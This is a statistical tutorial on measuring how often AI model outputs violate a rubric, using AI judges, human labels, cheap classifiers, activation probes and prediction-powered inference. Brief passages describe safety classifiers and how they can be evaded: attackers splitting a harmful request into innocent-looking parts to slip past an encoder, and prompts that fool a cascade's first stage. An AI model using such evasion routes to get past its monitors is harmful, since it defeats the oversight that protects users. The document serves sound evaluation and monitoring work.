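A judge may rely on a reference answer more than on its own reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 deliberately false reference solutions to physics questions. Its average error rose from 18.5% to 36.9% of the available marks, but its marks were just as consistent when it repeated the grading. The evaluator can include a few false references to test whether the judge detects them.

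**Choice of judge model.** A second judge, preferably from another developer, shows which verdicts depend on the model. Yagubyan's two judges picked the same winner on 22 of 29 pairs (76%). But two judges can agree on a mistake. Tiwari's two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people. In the physics study, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that human markers had given zero. Most of these answers gave a plausible but wrong number in the right format.

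Disagreement between judges helps find errors only on some tasks. On physics questions, the 20% of answers on which the five models disagreed most contained 59% of their total marking error. On the essays, picking those with the most disagreement found less error than picking at random.

### Labelling a random set

A judge can pass all these tests and still apply the rubric too strictly. To measure its error rate, the evaluator draws outputs at random from the collection under study and has people grade them with the judge's rubric. At least two people should grade each output independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's grades or which model produced the output. The evaluator reports how often the graders agree and settles disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. The evaluator should exclude outputs used to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge will probably do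 better on them than on new ones.

The evaluator then compares the judge's verdicts with the labels. Suppose people have identified 50 violations, and the judge flags 45 of them. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96%. If it also flags 10 of 1,000 outputs that people consider clean, its specificity is 99%, with an interval of 98.2% to 99.5%. These are Wilson intervals, which suit proportions near 0 or 1 better than the usual interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

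Finding 50 violations takes a lot of labelling when violations are rare. If people would call 1.1% of outputs violations, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 11. A judge that catches 10 of those 11 has a sensitivity somewhere between 62% and 98%. The evaluator can add known violations from earlier tests, but the estimate of sensitivity will be too high if those are more blatant than the ones in the collection. Labelling only the outputs the judge flagged won't reveal the violations it missed.

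### Why plain agreement misleads

The share of outputs on which the judge and people agree is easy to calculate, but it is a poor measure of how well the judge detects violations when they are rare. If people label 1,000 outputs and find 20 violations, a judge that flags nothing still agrees with them on 98% of the outputs.

| Judge | Violations flagged | Clean outputs flagged | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
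|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Catches half | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 98.0% | 0.49 |
| Catches 90% | 18 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 98.8% | 0.74 |

A judge that never flags anything agrees with people 98% of the time, as often as one that finds half the violations. Cohen's kappa separates them by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

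Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge flagged outputs at random at its usual rate. The judge that catches half the violations flags 2% of outputs, the same share as people do. By chance, the judge and people would both flag an output 0.02 × 0.02 of the time and both pass it 0.98 × 0.98 of the time, so p_e is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49.

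Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If half of the 1,000 outputs were violations, a judge with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a kappa of 0.89 instead of 0.74, even though its agreement would fall to 94.5%. Kappas from sets with different violation rates are therefore not comparable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is zero for a judge that flags outputs at random, and 0.89 for this judge at either violation rate.

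### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In the worked example, the judge would flag 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs, or 2%. The rate that people would find may be quite different. The judge's flags consist of the violations it catches and the clean outputs it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

"True" here means according to human labels. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

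observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for it gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI judges. If the observed rate is 2%, the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity is 0.99, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.89, or 1.1%. If the specificity is 0.985 instead, the true rate is 0.005 / 0.885, or 0.6%.

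| Specificity | False flags among the 2,000 | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 0.995 | 492 | 1.7% |
| 0.990 | 989 | 1.1% |
| 0.985 | 1,492 | 0.6% |
| 0.980 | 2,000 | 0% |

Lowering the specificity by half a percentage point reduces the estimate from 1.1% to 0.6%. Sensitivity has much less effect here, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 only raises the estimate from 1.1% to 1.3%. A set of 1,000 clean outputs is too small to reliably distinguish a specificity of 0.990 from one of 0.985, because the expected difference is only 10 false flags versus 15.

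Common behaviours don't have this problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2% to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them, and correcting for its errors raised the rate only to 26.5%. If the specificity were half a percentage point lower, the corrected rate would be 26.0%.

The formula gives a negative rate when the judge flags fewer outputs than its estimated false-positive rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a specificity of 91 in 94, or 96.8%, so it treats any observed rate below 3.2% as a corrected rate of zero. A corrected rate of zero does not show that the behaviour is absent, because the specificity estimate may be too low or too imprecise.

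An observed violation rate of zero is not reassuring if the judge misses most violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. When such a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate, and people have to look for failures themselves.

When a behaviour is rare, the evaluator can apply the correction only to a group of outputs in which it is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for harm to pregnant people in police crash reports, of which about one in a thousand was relevant, and corrected the count only within the reports that its search had picked out. This keeps false flags from dominating the count, but the evaluator still has to check the remaining outputs for cases the search missed.

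### Intervals for a corrected rate

A corrected rate needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval based on this variance:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged outputs, and θ is the corrected rate. The judge's specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ outputs that people labelled clean, and its sensitivity q₁ from m₁ outputs that people labelled as violations. The full method adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

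In the worked example, suppose the judge has graded all 100,000 outputs and the human labels cover the 1,000 clean outputs and 50 violations described above. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 0.3% to 1.8%. About 96% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, so judging more outputs would hardly narrow the interval. With ten times as many labeled clean outputs and the same error rates, the interval would be 0.9% to 1.4%.

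Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. Their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

A weak judge is hard to correct because the denominator is the square of Youden's J. Halving J makes the standard error at least twice as large if the other terms stay the same. Fiedler estimated a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large when it graded a small Gemma model's answers to biology questions, and the interval for the corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

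Human labels alone sometimes give a better estimate than a judge's verdicts corrected with those labels. Suppose the true rate is 1.1% and people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs. The share of violations among those labels has a standard error of 0.33 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct 100,000 verdicts from a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 gives a slightly larger standard error, 0.37 points. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction improves the estimate. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both violations and clean outputs, the correction helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preference votes met the condition. Prediction-powered inference can avoid this loss of precision by giving a weak judge's verdicts less weight.

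The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when labels are already available from another set. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if violations are more common in the labelled set than in the new one, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. But these can easily differ. For example, a judge that catches 90% of crude requests for weapon instructions may catch far fewer when the outputs hide the same content in a story.

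### When people disagree

Human labels also contain mistakes, which matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are real violations, and people label all 20 correctly but also mark 5 clean outputs as violations. A perfect judge would then appear to miss 5 of 25 violations, so its measured sensitivity would be 80% instead of 100%, even though people mislabeled only 0.5% of the outputs.

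The evaluator can have another person review every output on which the judge and the label differ, without revealing which verdict came from the judge. Reviewing only these outputs favours the judge, because the review misses mistakes the judge shares with the human labellers. The reviewer should therefore also check, in the same way, a random sample of the outputs on which the judge and the label agree.

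People may disagree on a label without either being mistaken, because some read the rubric differently or have different views of what counts as dangerous advice. Even on the short physics questions, the three markers in Yeadon and colleagues' study all gave the same mark on only 76.7% of answers. Disputed outputs are usually the hardest to grade, so removing them would make the judge look better and leave a set that no longer represents the collection.

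The rule for settling disagreements between human labelers can change the violation rate. Suppose three people each grade the same 1,000 outputs. All three call 10 of them violations, exactly two call another 12 violations, and only one calls a further 20 violations. The violation rate is 1.0% if the rule requires all three votes, 2.2% if it requires a majority, and 4.2% if one vote is enough. Lee and colleagues assume that such a rule exists, and note that where people systematically disagree, the quantity to estimate may have to be a distribution of human judgments. A simple version is the average share of people who would call an output a violation, which is 2.5% here. If disputed outputs are common, the evaluator should report the rate under more than one rule, or rewrite the rubric and have people label the outputs again.

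## Choosing a cheap classifier to run on every output

Human labels show how far to trust the judge, but grading every output with it still costs too much. In the worked example, the judge would cost $5,000 and fail 2% of the outputs, while the cheap classifier costs $20 and flags 4.54%. The judge's verdicts on a random sample will later be used to correct the 4.54%, so even a badly biased classifier can be useful if its flags or scores correlate well with the judge's verdicts.

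### Correlation with the judge

Count each flag by the classifier and each fail by the judge as 1, and everything else as 0. If the classifier flags a share c of the outputs, the judge would fail a share j, and a share b belongs to both groups, the correlation is

ρ = (b − c × j) / √( c(1 − c) × j(1 − j) )

The numerator is the overlap between the two groups beyond what chance would produce. In the worked example, c is 0.0454, j is 0.02 and b is 0.016, so the correlation is 0.0151 / 0.0291, or 0.52. At best, the correction in the next section removes ρ² (here 27%) of the variance that comes from judging only a sample.

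The agreement rate is as misleading here as it is between a judge and human labels. This classifier agrees with the judge on 96.7% of the outputs, but one that flagged nothing would agree on 98%. A classifier with a correlation of −0.52 would be as useful as this one, because the evaluator could reverse its flags.

When violations are rare, false flags lower the correlation much more than missed violations do, as figures from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) show. The paper checked three refusal detectors against human labels on 200 responses: a list of 31 phrases such as "I cannot", a fine-tuned judge model, and GPT-4o with a prompt, which was the most accurate at 94.0%. The table compares the phrase list with the fine-tuned judge. Its last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts, and the last also assumes the same error rates in a collection where only 2% of responses are refusals.

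| | Refusals caught | Other responses wrongly flagged | Correlation with people | Correlation at 2% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 53 of 94 | 4 of 106 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 87 of 94 | 13 of 106 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The fine-tuned judge is clearly better when refusals are common. When only 2% of outputs are refusals, it has no advantage, because its extra false flags would outnumber the extra refusals it catches. These correlations are rough because they are based on only 4 and 13 false flags, but an evaluator should still measure a classifier at the violation rate of the actual collection.

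### Types of classifier

| Type | How it works | Cost per output | Repeatability on the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Searches for set phrases or patterns | Almost nothing | Exact |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | A small model trained on labelled examples returns a score | Very low | High; rounding can matter near the threshold |
| Probe | A small classifier takes the evaluated model's internal numbers as input | Almost nothing if the model is running anyway | High |
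| Small prompted model | A cheaper language model grades with a rubric | Low to moderate | Varies by model |
| Student model | A small model learns from the judge's own verdicts | Depends on its size | Depends on its type |

**Keyword rules** work best when the behaviour has fixed wording. On responses to a different set of prompts, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with people 90.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the phrase list above. A trained classifier called WildGuard reached 96.3%.

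A rule's errors can also differ between evaluated models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) graded the answers of 36 models with a rule that looked for the words "Final answer". On open-form mathematics, the rule understated the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 5.4 points and the 70B version by 30.4 points, mostly because the larger model often didn't follow the format. Using the rule alone to compare the two models' accuracy would therefore be misleading.

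Language models can write more elaborate rules. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short scoring programs, then combined the votes of the best ones. The programs picked the preferred answer in a pair 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. They ran about 47 times as fast as a 13-billion-parameter judge.

**Fine-tuned text classifiers** are often encoders, models that read a whole text at once and return a score instead of writing a reply. Gisserot-Boukhlef's team trained a 210-million-parameter encoder on about a million verdicts from a much larger model. The encoder matched the larger model's verdict on 97.7% of multiple-choice answers and 93.9% of mathematics answers, while the rule matched it on 88.8% and 87.3%. For these two types of question, training on 100,000 verdicts worked about as well as training on a million.

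*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of a 150-million-parameter encoder with that of Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters. On one machine with eight older GPUs, the encoder graded 245 conversations per second and Llama Guard graded 1.3. At those speeds, the encoder would grade 100,000 similar conversations in 7 minutes for about $2.50 in machine time, while Llama Guard would take 21 hours and cost about $470.

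The encoder graded only the last question and answer. The encoder missed about half of the harmful cases when an attacker had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. That figure is rough because the test labels described the original prompts, not the models' answers.

**Small prompted models** need no training data because the evaluator can give them the judge's rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three of them with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Jev graded 5,003 items for $0.06, while the prompted models cost 29 to 325 times as much, or about $2 to $20. In 27 accuracy comparisons with the prompted models, Jev was significantly worse in 4 and significantly better in 4. Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens, so having it read 3,000 tokens for each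 of the 100,000 outputs would cost $12.60.

Repeatability varied between models. About 3% of Jev's verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once in five passes. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the prompted models, gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items from other tests. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, returned identical probabilities in two runs minutes apart.

Jev and the prompted models also made the same mistakes. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the prompted models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch consider this a drawback, because a second model can't correct errors it shares with the first. But shared mistakes help when estimating the judge's rate, because they raise the classifier's correlation with the judge. The resulting estimate still contains those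 mistakes, so the evaluator needs the human labels described in the previous section to find them.

### Students trained on the judge's verdicts

A student model is trained to predict the judge's verdicts. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to check whether how-to instructions contained a mistake serious enough to prevent success, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 73,000 of those verdicts. On 200 test items, the student agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time. It agreed with the majority verdict of three people 80.5% of the time, close to GPT-5's 83.0%.

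Training on that many verdicts makes sense only if the judge is cheap or the student will be used for a long time. GPT-5 cost about $15 for 7,000 items. At the worked example's $0.05 per verdict, 73,000 verdicts would cost $3,650, most of what it would cost to judge every output.

A much smaller student can be enough when the wording is distinctive. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group in August 2026, describes one built to search about 2.8 million pages of Californian police records for the first page of any notice telling an officer that they were under investigation. GPT-4o-mini proposed labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a person reviewed them. This produced 1,648 labelled pages, 291 of them notices. At $0.05 each, 1,648 verdicts would cost about $82.

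The student model was a logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word or word pair. Five extra features recorded whether "you" appeared near "subject" or "witness", because notices to witnesses look almost the same. The model took up one megabyte. It was trained on 1,186 pages labeled by Claude. On 462 pages that people had reviewed, it found 92.7% of the notices, and 72.7% of its flags were correct.

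Two alternatives more complex than the regression did no better. A fine-tuned encoder gave less stable results, probably because it had too little data. Combining the regression with a second model improved the score in cross-validation, which used mostly Claude's labels, but not on the human-reviewed pages. Andrews concludes that the combination had learned Claude's quirks. Learning them is a fault in a tool for finding notices, but it would help a classifier used only to predict the verdicts of the judge that labelled its training data.

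The labelled pages came from a sample that deliberately favoured likely notices, so the 72.7% does not apply to the whole archive, and the labels do not show how common notices are there.

### Probes and Anthropic's cheap monitors

A probe takes a model's activations as input, which are the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Anyone with the hardware can therefore use a probe on an open-weight model, but only the developer can use one on a closed model. An evaluator who has only the stored outputs must run them through the model again, which takes much less time than generating them.

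In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes as a way to detect attempts to obtain information about biological weapons using little compute. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They also tried retraining only the last layer of the main model and reusing the rest of its computation. They compared these methods with separate classifiers of several sizes, and reported the compute each classifier used as a share of the main model's.

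| Method | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate classifier, which cost 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Close to the separate classifier that cost 25% |

The moving-average probe scores every token, averages the scores of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt still stands out. The cost figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential. All these classifiers graded users' prompts, so an evaluator who wants to grade a model's answers would have to test them again on answers.

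Google DeepMind reported better results for probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on detecting prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. The best probes made about as few errors as prompted Gemini 2.5 models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Earlier designs trained on short prompts had failed on long ones. However, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), from November, describes probes used alone as less accurate than classifiers based on language models.

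Activations change slightly with batch size and number format, for the same reasons that a judge's token scores do. In September, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether this changes a probe's verdicts. Khatri trained 768 probes on three open models to recognise spam and the sentiment of film reviews, then compared their verdicts on the same items across batch sizes and number formats.

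| Where the probe read the activations | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% |
| 20th generated token, all items | 2.8% |
| 20th generated token, same text in both runs | 0.15% |
| 20th generated token, different text | 12.9% |

Most of the changes came from differences in the generated text. When two BF16 runs differed only in batch size, a quarter of the items had different tokens by the 20th position. In FP32, changing the batch size altered no verdict in 201,960 comparisons. Average accuracy shifted by only 0.31 points at the 20th token, so, as with judges, it did not reflect most of the changes.

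An evaluator can avoid the main cause of changed verdicts by storing the outputs and running the probe on the stored text. At a rate of 0.08%, about 80 of 100,000 verdicts would change. The rate may be higher for safety probes, since both of Khatri's tasks were fairly easy and no batch was larger than 16. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained from different random starting points varied considerably.

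### Scores and thresholds

Most of these classifiers return a score, and an evaluator chooses the threshold at which an output is flagged. Suppose the classifier in the worked example returns scores from 0 to 1 and flags every output that scores 0.5 or higher.

| Score | Outputs | Judge would fail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 3,540 | 800 | 23% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 10,460 | 300 | 2.9% |
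| Below 0.2 | 85,000 | 100 | 0.12% |

A flag does not distinguish an output with an 80% chance of failing from one with a 23% chance. Replacing each output's flag with the share of failures in its band raises the correlation with the judge from 0.52 to 0.63, and ρ² from 0.27 to 0.40, at no extra cost. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) uses ten such bands to estimate how often Pinterest users see certain kinds of content.

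If the evaluator has to use a flag, the best threshold depends on its purpose:

| Threshold | Outputs flagged | Violations among them | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 4,540 | 1,600 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 15,000 | 1,900 | 0.32 |

The lowest threshold catches the most violations but has the weakest correlation, so a good threshold for finding violations can be a poor one for estimating their rate.

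A score can be useful without being a true probability. In Andrews' model, only about one in five pages that scored 0.44 were notices, but pages with higher scores were still more likely to be notices. An evaluator can therefore keep the raw scores and work out later what probability each range of scores corresponds to.

### Judging only the flagged outputs

Running the classifier on every output and sending only the flagged ones to the judge saves money but underestimates the violation rate. In the worked example, the judge would grade 4,540 outputs for $227 and find 1,600 violations, so the evaluator would report a rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 2%. Spending more on the flagged outputs wouldn't correct this, because the other 400 violations aren't among them. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would raise the cost to $750 and the reported rate to 1.9%, but the evaluator still wouldn't know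 how many violations the classifier had missed.

The opposite arrangement overcounts, because the judge never checks the classifier's false flags. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) accepts a small classifier's refusal flags as final and sends only the remaining responses to a judge. In the worked example, this would give 4,540 flags plus the 400 violations that the judge finds, or 4.94%.

Judging only flagged outputs does suit a search for cases to act on, such as accounts to block. Anthropic's team tested this design with a probe or retrained layer as the first stage and a full-size classifier as the second. The cost is

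total cost = first stage + f × second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that pass to the second stage. With a probe at 0.1% and f at 5%, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the full-size classifier on everything. The best combinations cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed some of its false alarms. The team did not test attackers who knew about the design, and a prompt that fools the first stage never reaches the second.

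Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, so the probe decided clear positives and clear negatives, and a language model graded only the uncertain cases. When the language model graded 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. Rao and Callison-Burch found smaller gains when they ran Jev first and passed uncertain items to one of the three small prompted models. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, this never beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points, so the main benefit was lower cost.

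Skipping low-scoring items is risky when there are many of them. In the police archive, 91.4% of pages, about 2.6 million, scored below 0.1. Humans reviewed at most a few hundred pages in that range and found no notices. If one in a thousand of the 2.6 million pages were a notice, discarding those pages would lose 2,600 notices.

To measure a rate, the evaluator needs a random sample that includes unflagged outputs. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs from the worked example, about 955 would be unflagged, and the judge would find about 4 violations among them. These few violations are the only evidence of what the classifier misses. A later section explains how to draw more of the sample from high-scoring outputs without biasing the result.

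The sample matters even more if the developer already blocks whatever the classifier flags, because the remaining violations are the ones the classifier misses. Xu and colleagues use the phrase "grading our own homework" to describe measuring with the same signal used for enforcement.

### Keeping training and correction apart

The judged sample can correct the classifier only if it shows how the classifier performs on outputs it has not learned from. Suppose an evaluator trains the classifier on the 1,000 judged outputs and the classifier memorises them. It then makes no errors on those outputs, so the correction is zero. If the classifier still flags 4.54% of the collection, the evaluator reports that figure unchanged. *MEC* (2026) calls this reuse "double-dipping". Choosing keywords, a threshold or a prompt by trying them on the judged sample is a milder form of the same mistake.

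The simplest remedy is to split the sample, for example by training on 500 judged outputs and using the other 500 for the correction. This removes the bias but leaves only half the verdicts for each job. Cross-fitting uses all of them for both:

1. Divide the 1,000 judged outputs at random into five groups of 200.
2. Train five classifiers, each on four of the groups.
3. Score each judged output with the one classifier that did not train on it, and compare that score with the judge's verdict.
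4. Score the unjudged outputs with all five classifiers and average the results.

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduces this method and shows that its estimate is unbiased. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) proves the same for a broader set of estimates. If the five classifiers are similar, cross-fitting also reduces precision only slightly. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same large-sample variance formula for cross-fitting as for a classifier fixed in advance.

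Cross-fitting can't make up for a shortage of examples. The 1,000 judged outputs contain about 20 violations, so each classifier would learn from about 16, while the police-records student had 291 notices in its labelled set. When violations are this rare, the evaluator should train the classifier on other data, such as verdicts from earlier evaluations, and keep the whole random sample for the correction. The training data need not be random, so a good way to collect it is to search for likely violations and have the judge grade those.

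A classifier meant for new questions needs to be tested on questions that weren't in its training set. Jeon and colleagues had answers from 16 models to each question, and they put all the answers to a question in either the training set or the test set. If they had split the answers at random, the classifier could have scored well by learning which questions tended to produce harmful answers.

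## Estimating a rate from all classifier scores and a judged sample

In the worked example, the cheap classifier flags 4.54% of the 100,000 outputs, while the judge would fail 2%. An evaluator can correct the classifier's rate by having the judge grade a random sample and adjusting for the average gap between the classifier's and the judge's results on that sample. Judging a sample of 2,000 outputs would cost $100.

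### Subtracting the average gap

As before, count each fail and each flag as 1 and everything else as 0. A typical sample would contain about 40 fails and 91 flags, but chance makes every sample a little different. Suppose the evaluator draws this one:

| | Classifier flags | Classifier does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge fails | 35 | 8 | 43 |
| Judge passes | 60 | 1,897 | 1,957 |
| Total | 95 | 1,905 | 2,000 |

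The classifier flags 4.75% of the sample and the judge fails 2.15%, a gap of 2.60 percentage points. The classifier flags 4.54% of the whole collection, so subtracting the gap gives an estimated failure rate of 1.94%.

The verdicts alone would have given 2.15%. The two estimates differ because the classifier, by chance, flagged 4.75% of the sample but only 4.54% of the collection. A sample with too many flags probably has too many violations as well, so lowering the estimate makes sense. However, subtracting the whole 0.21-point gap treats every extra flag as an extra violation. Only about 35% of the classifier's flags are correct by the judge's standard, so the adjustment should be about a third as large.

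The evaluator can make it smaller by giving the classifier a weight w:

estimate = w × (mean score over all outputs) + mean over the sample of (verdict − w × score)

With w = 1, this is the same as subtracting the whole gap. With w = 0, the classifier has no effect and the estimate is the judge's rate in the sample. With w = 0.35, the estimate is 0.35 × 4.54% + (2.15% − 0.35 × 4.75%), or 2.08%.

### Why a bad classifier does not bias the estimate

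The estimate is unbiased for any fixed w, however bad the classifier is. Let J be the judge's failure rate on the whole collection and C the classifier's mean score on it. The estimate is wC plus the sample mean of (verdict − w × score). Averaged over all possible random samples, that sample mean is J − wC, so the estimate averages J.

A bad classifier can make the estimate less precise. If it flagged a random 40% of the outputs and w were 1, the estimates would still centre on 2%, but their standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the judge's verdicts alone.

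The cancellation depends on a random sample. If the judge graded only flagged outputs, it would fail about 35% of them, so the gap would appear to be 65 points and the corrected rate would be about −60%. Samples in which some outputs are more likely to be judged than others need a further correction, which the next section covers.

### The best weight

The mean score over all outputs does not change from sample to sample, so all the sampling error comes from the second part of the formula. For a sample of n outputs, its variance is

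[ Var(verdict) − 2w × Cov(verdict, score) + w² × Var(score) ] / n

Strictly, sampling from a finite collection reduces the standard error a little further, here by a factor of 0.99.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

w = Cov(verdict, score) / Var(score)

In the worked example, the variance of the verdicts is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, and the variance of the scores is 0.0454 × 0.9546, or 0.0433. The covariance is 0.016 − 0.0454 × 0.02, or 0.0151. The best weight is therefore 0.35.

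| Weight | Standard error with 2,000 judged outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 (judge alone) | 0.31 points |
| 0.35 (best) | 0.27 points |
| 0.5 | 0.28 points |
| 0.7 | 0.31 points |
| 1 (whole gap subtracted) | 0.40 points |

Subtracting the whole gap (w = 1) is worse here than using no classifier. The judge and the classifier disagree on 3,340 of the 100,000 outputs, while the judge fails only 2,000, so the average gap is harder to estimate than the failure rate. In general, w = 1 beats using the judge alone only if the best weight is above 0.5. For a classifier that flags rare violations, that requires more than about half of its flags to be correct.

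Putting the best weight into the variance formula gives

Var(verdict) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between verdict and score. The previous section gave ρ² as 0.27 for this classifier, so the best weight multiplies the variance by 0.73. The standard error falls by the square root of that, from 0.31 to 0.27 points.

The evaluator has to estimate the best weight, usually from the judged sample. For a classifier that only flags or does not flag, the weight equals the judge's failure rate among flagged outputs minus its failure rate among unflagged ones. In the sample above, that is 35/95 − 8/1,905, or 0.36, and the estimated rate is 2.07%. The evaluator would get the same answer by measuring the failure rate separately in the flagged and unflagged groups and combining the two rates according to the size of each group in the whole collection:

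4.54% × 35/95 + 95.46% × 8/1,905 = 2.07%

Estimating the weight from the same verdicts can introduce a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. The exact weight matters little, since any value from 0.25 to 0.45 gives a standard error of 0.27 points here. If the sample contains very few violations, an evaluator can use the weight from an earlier evaluation instead.

The evaluator calculates the standard error by computing verdict − w × score for each judged output and dividing the standard deviation of these 2,000 numbers by √2,000. With w = 0.35, the standard error in this sample is 0.27 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.5% to 2.6%. Using the verdicts alone would give an interval of 1.5% to 2.8%.

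The same formula applies if the classifier returns a score instead of a flag. Replacing each output's flag with the failure rate in its score band, as in the previous section, raises ρ² to 0.40 and lowers the standard error to 0.24 points. The best weight is then 1, because each replacement value already equals the share of outputs in that band that the judge would fail.

### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

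Survey statisticians used this method long before anyone applied it to language models. A forester might estimate the timber on every plot by eye, measure a few random plots exactly, and use those measurements to correct the estimates. Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. The difference estimator takes the average eye estimate over all plots and subtracts the average error found on the measured plots. A regression estimator does the same after multiplying the eye estimates by a weight chosen from the data.

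Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues brought the approach to machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They point out that their formula for a mean is the difference estimator, and they extend the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. Their intervals are valid without any assumption about how the predictor works or how accurate it is. The original method has no weight to reduce the influence of poor predictions, so these can make its intervals wider than those from the labeled sample alone.

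Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added the weight to solve this problem. They show that in large samples the estimate with the best weight is never less precise than the estimate from the labels alone, and that estimating the weight from the data loses no precision. Their formula for the weight has an extra factor of 1 + n/N in the denominator, where N is the number of unlabelled items, because they average the classifier scores over the unlabelled items only. Averaging over all items, as in the worked example, gives exactly the same estimate without that factor. Their software, ppi_py, estimates the weight by default. Setting its "lam" option to 1 gives the unweighted method, and 0 uses the labels alone.

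According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), a team led by Chaganty had already proposed an essentially equivalent method in 2018 for evaluating language systems with the automatic metrics of the time. It made human labels only about 10% more efficient, because those metrics correlated weakly with human ratings.

In most of this literature, the AI judge is the cheap grader and people are the expensive graders. In the worked example, the classifier is cheap and the AI judge is expensive, but the formulas are the same.

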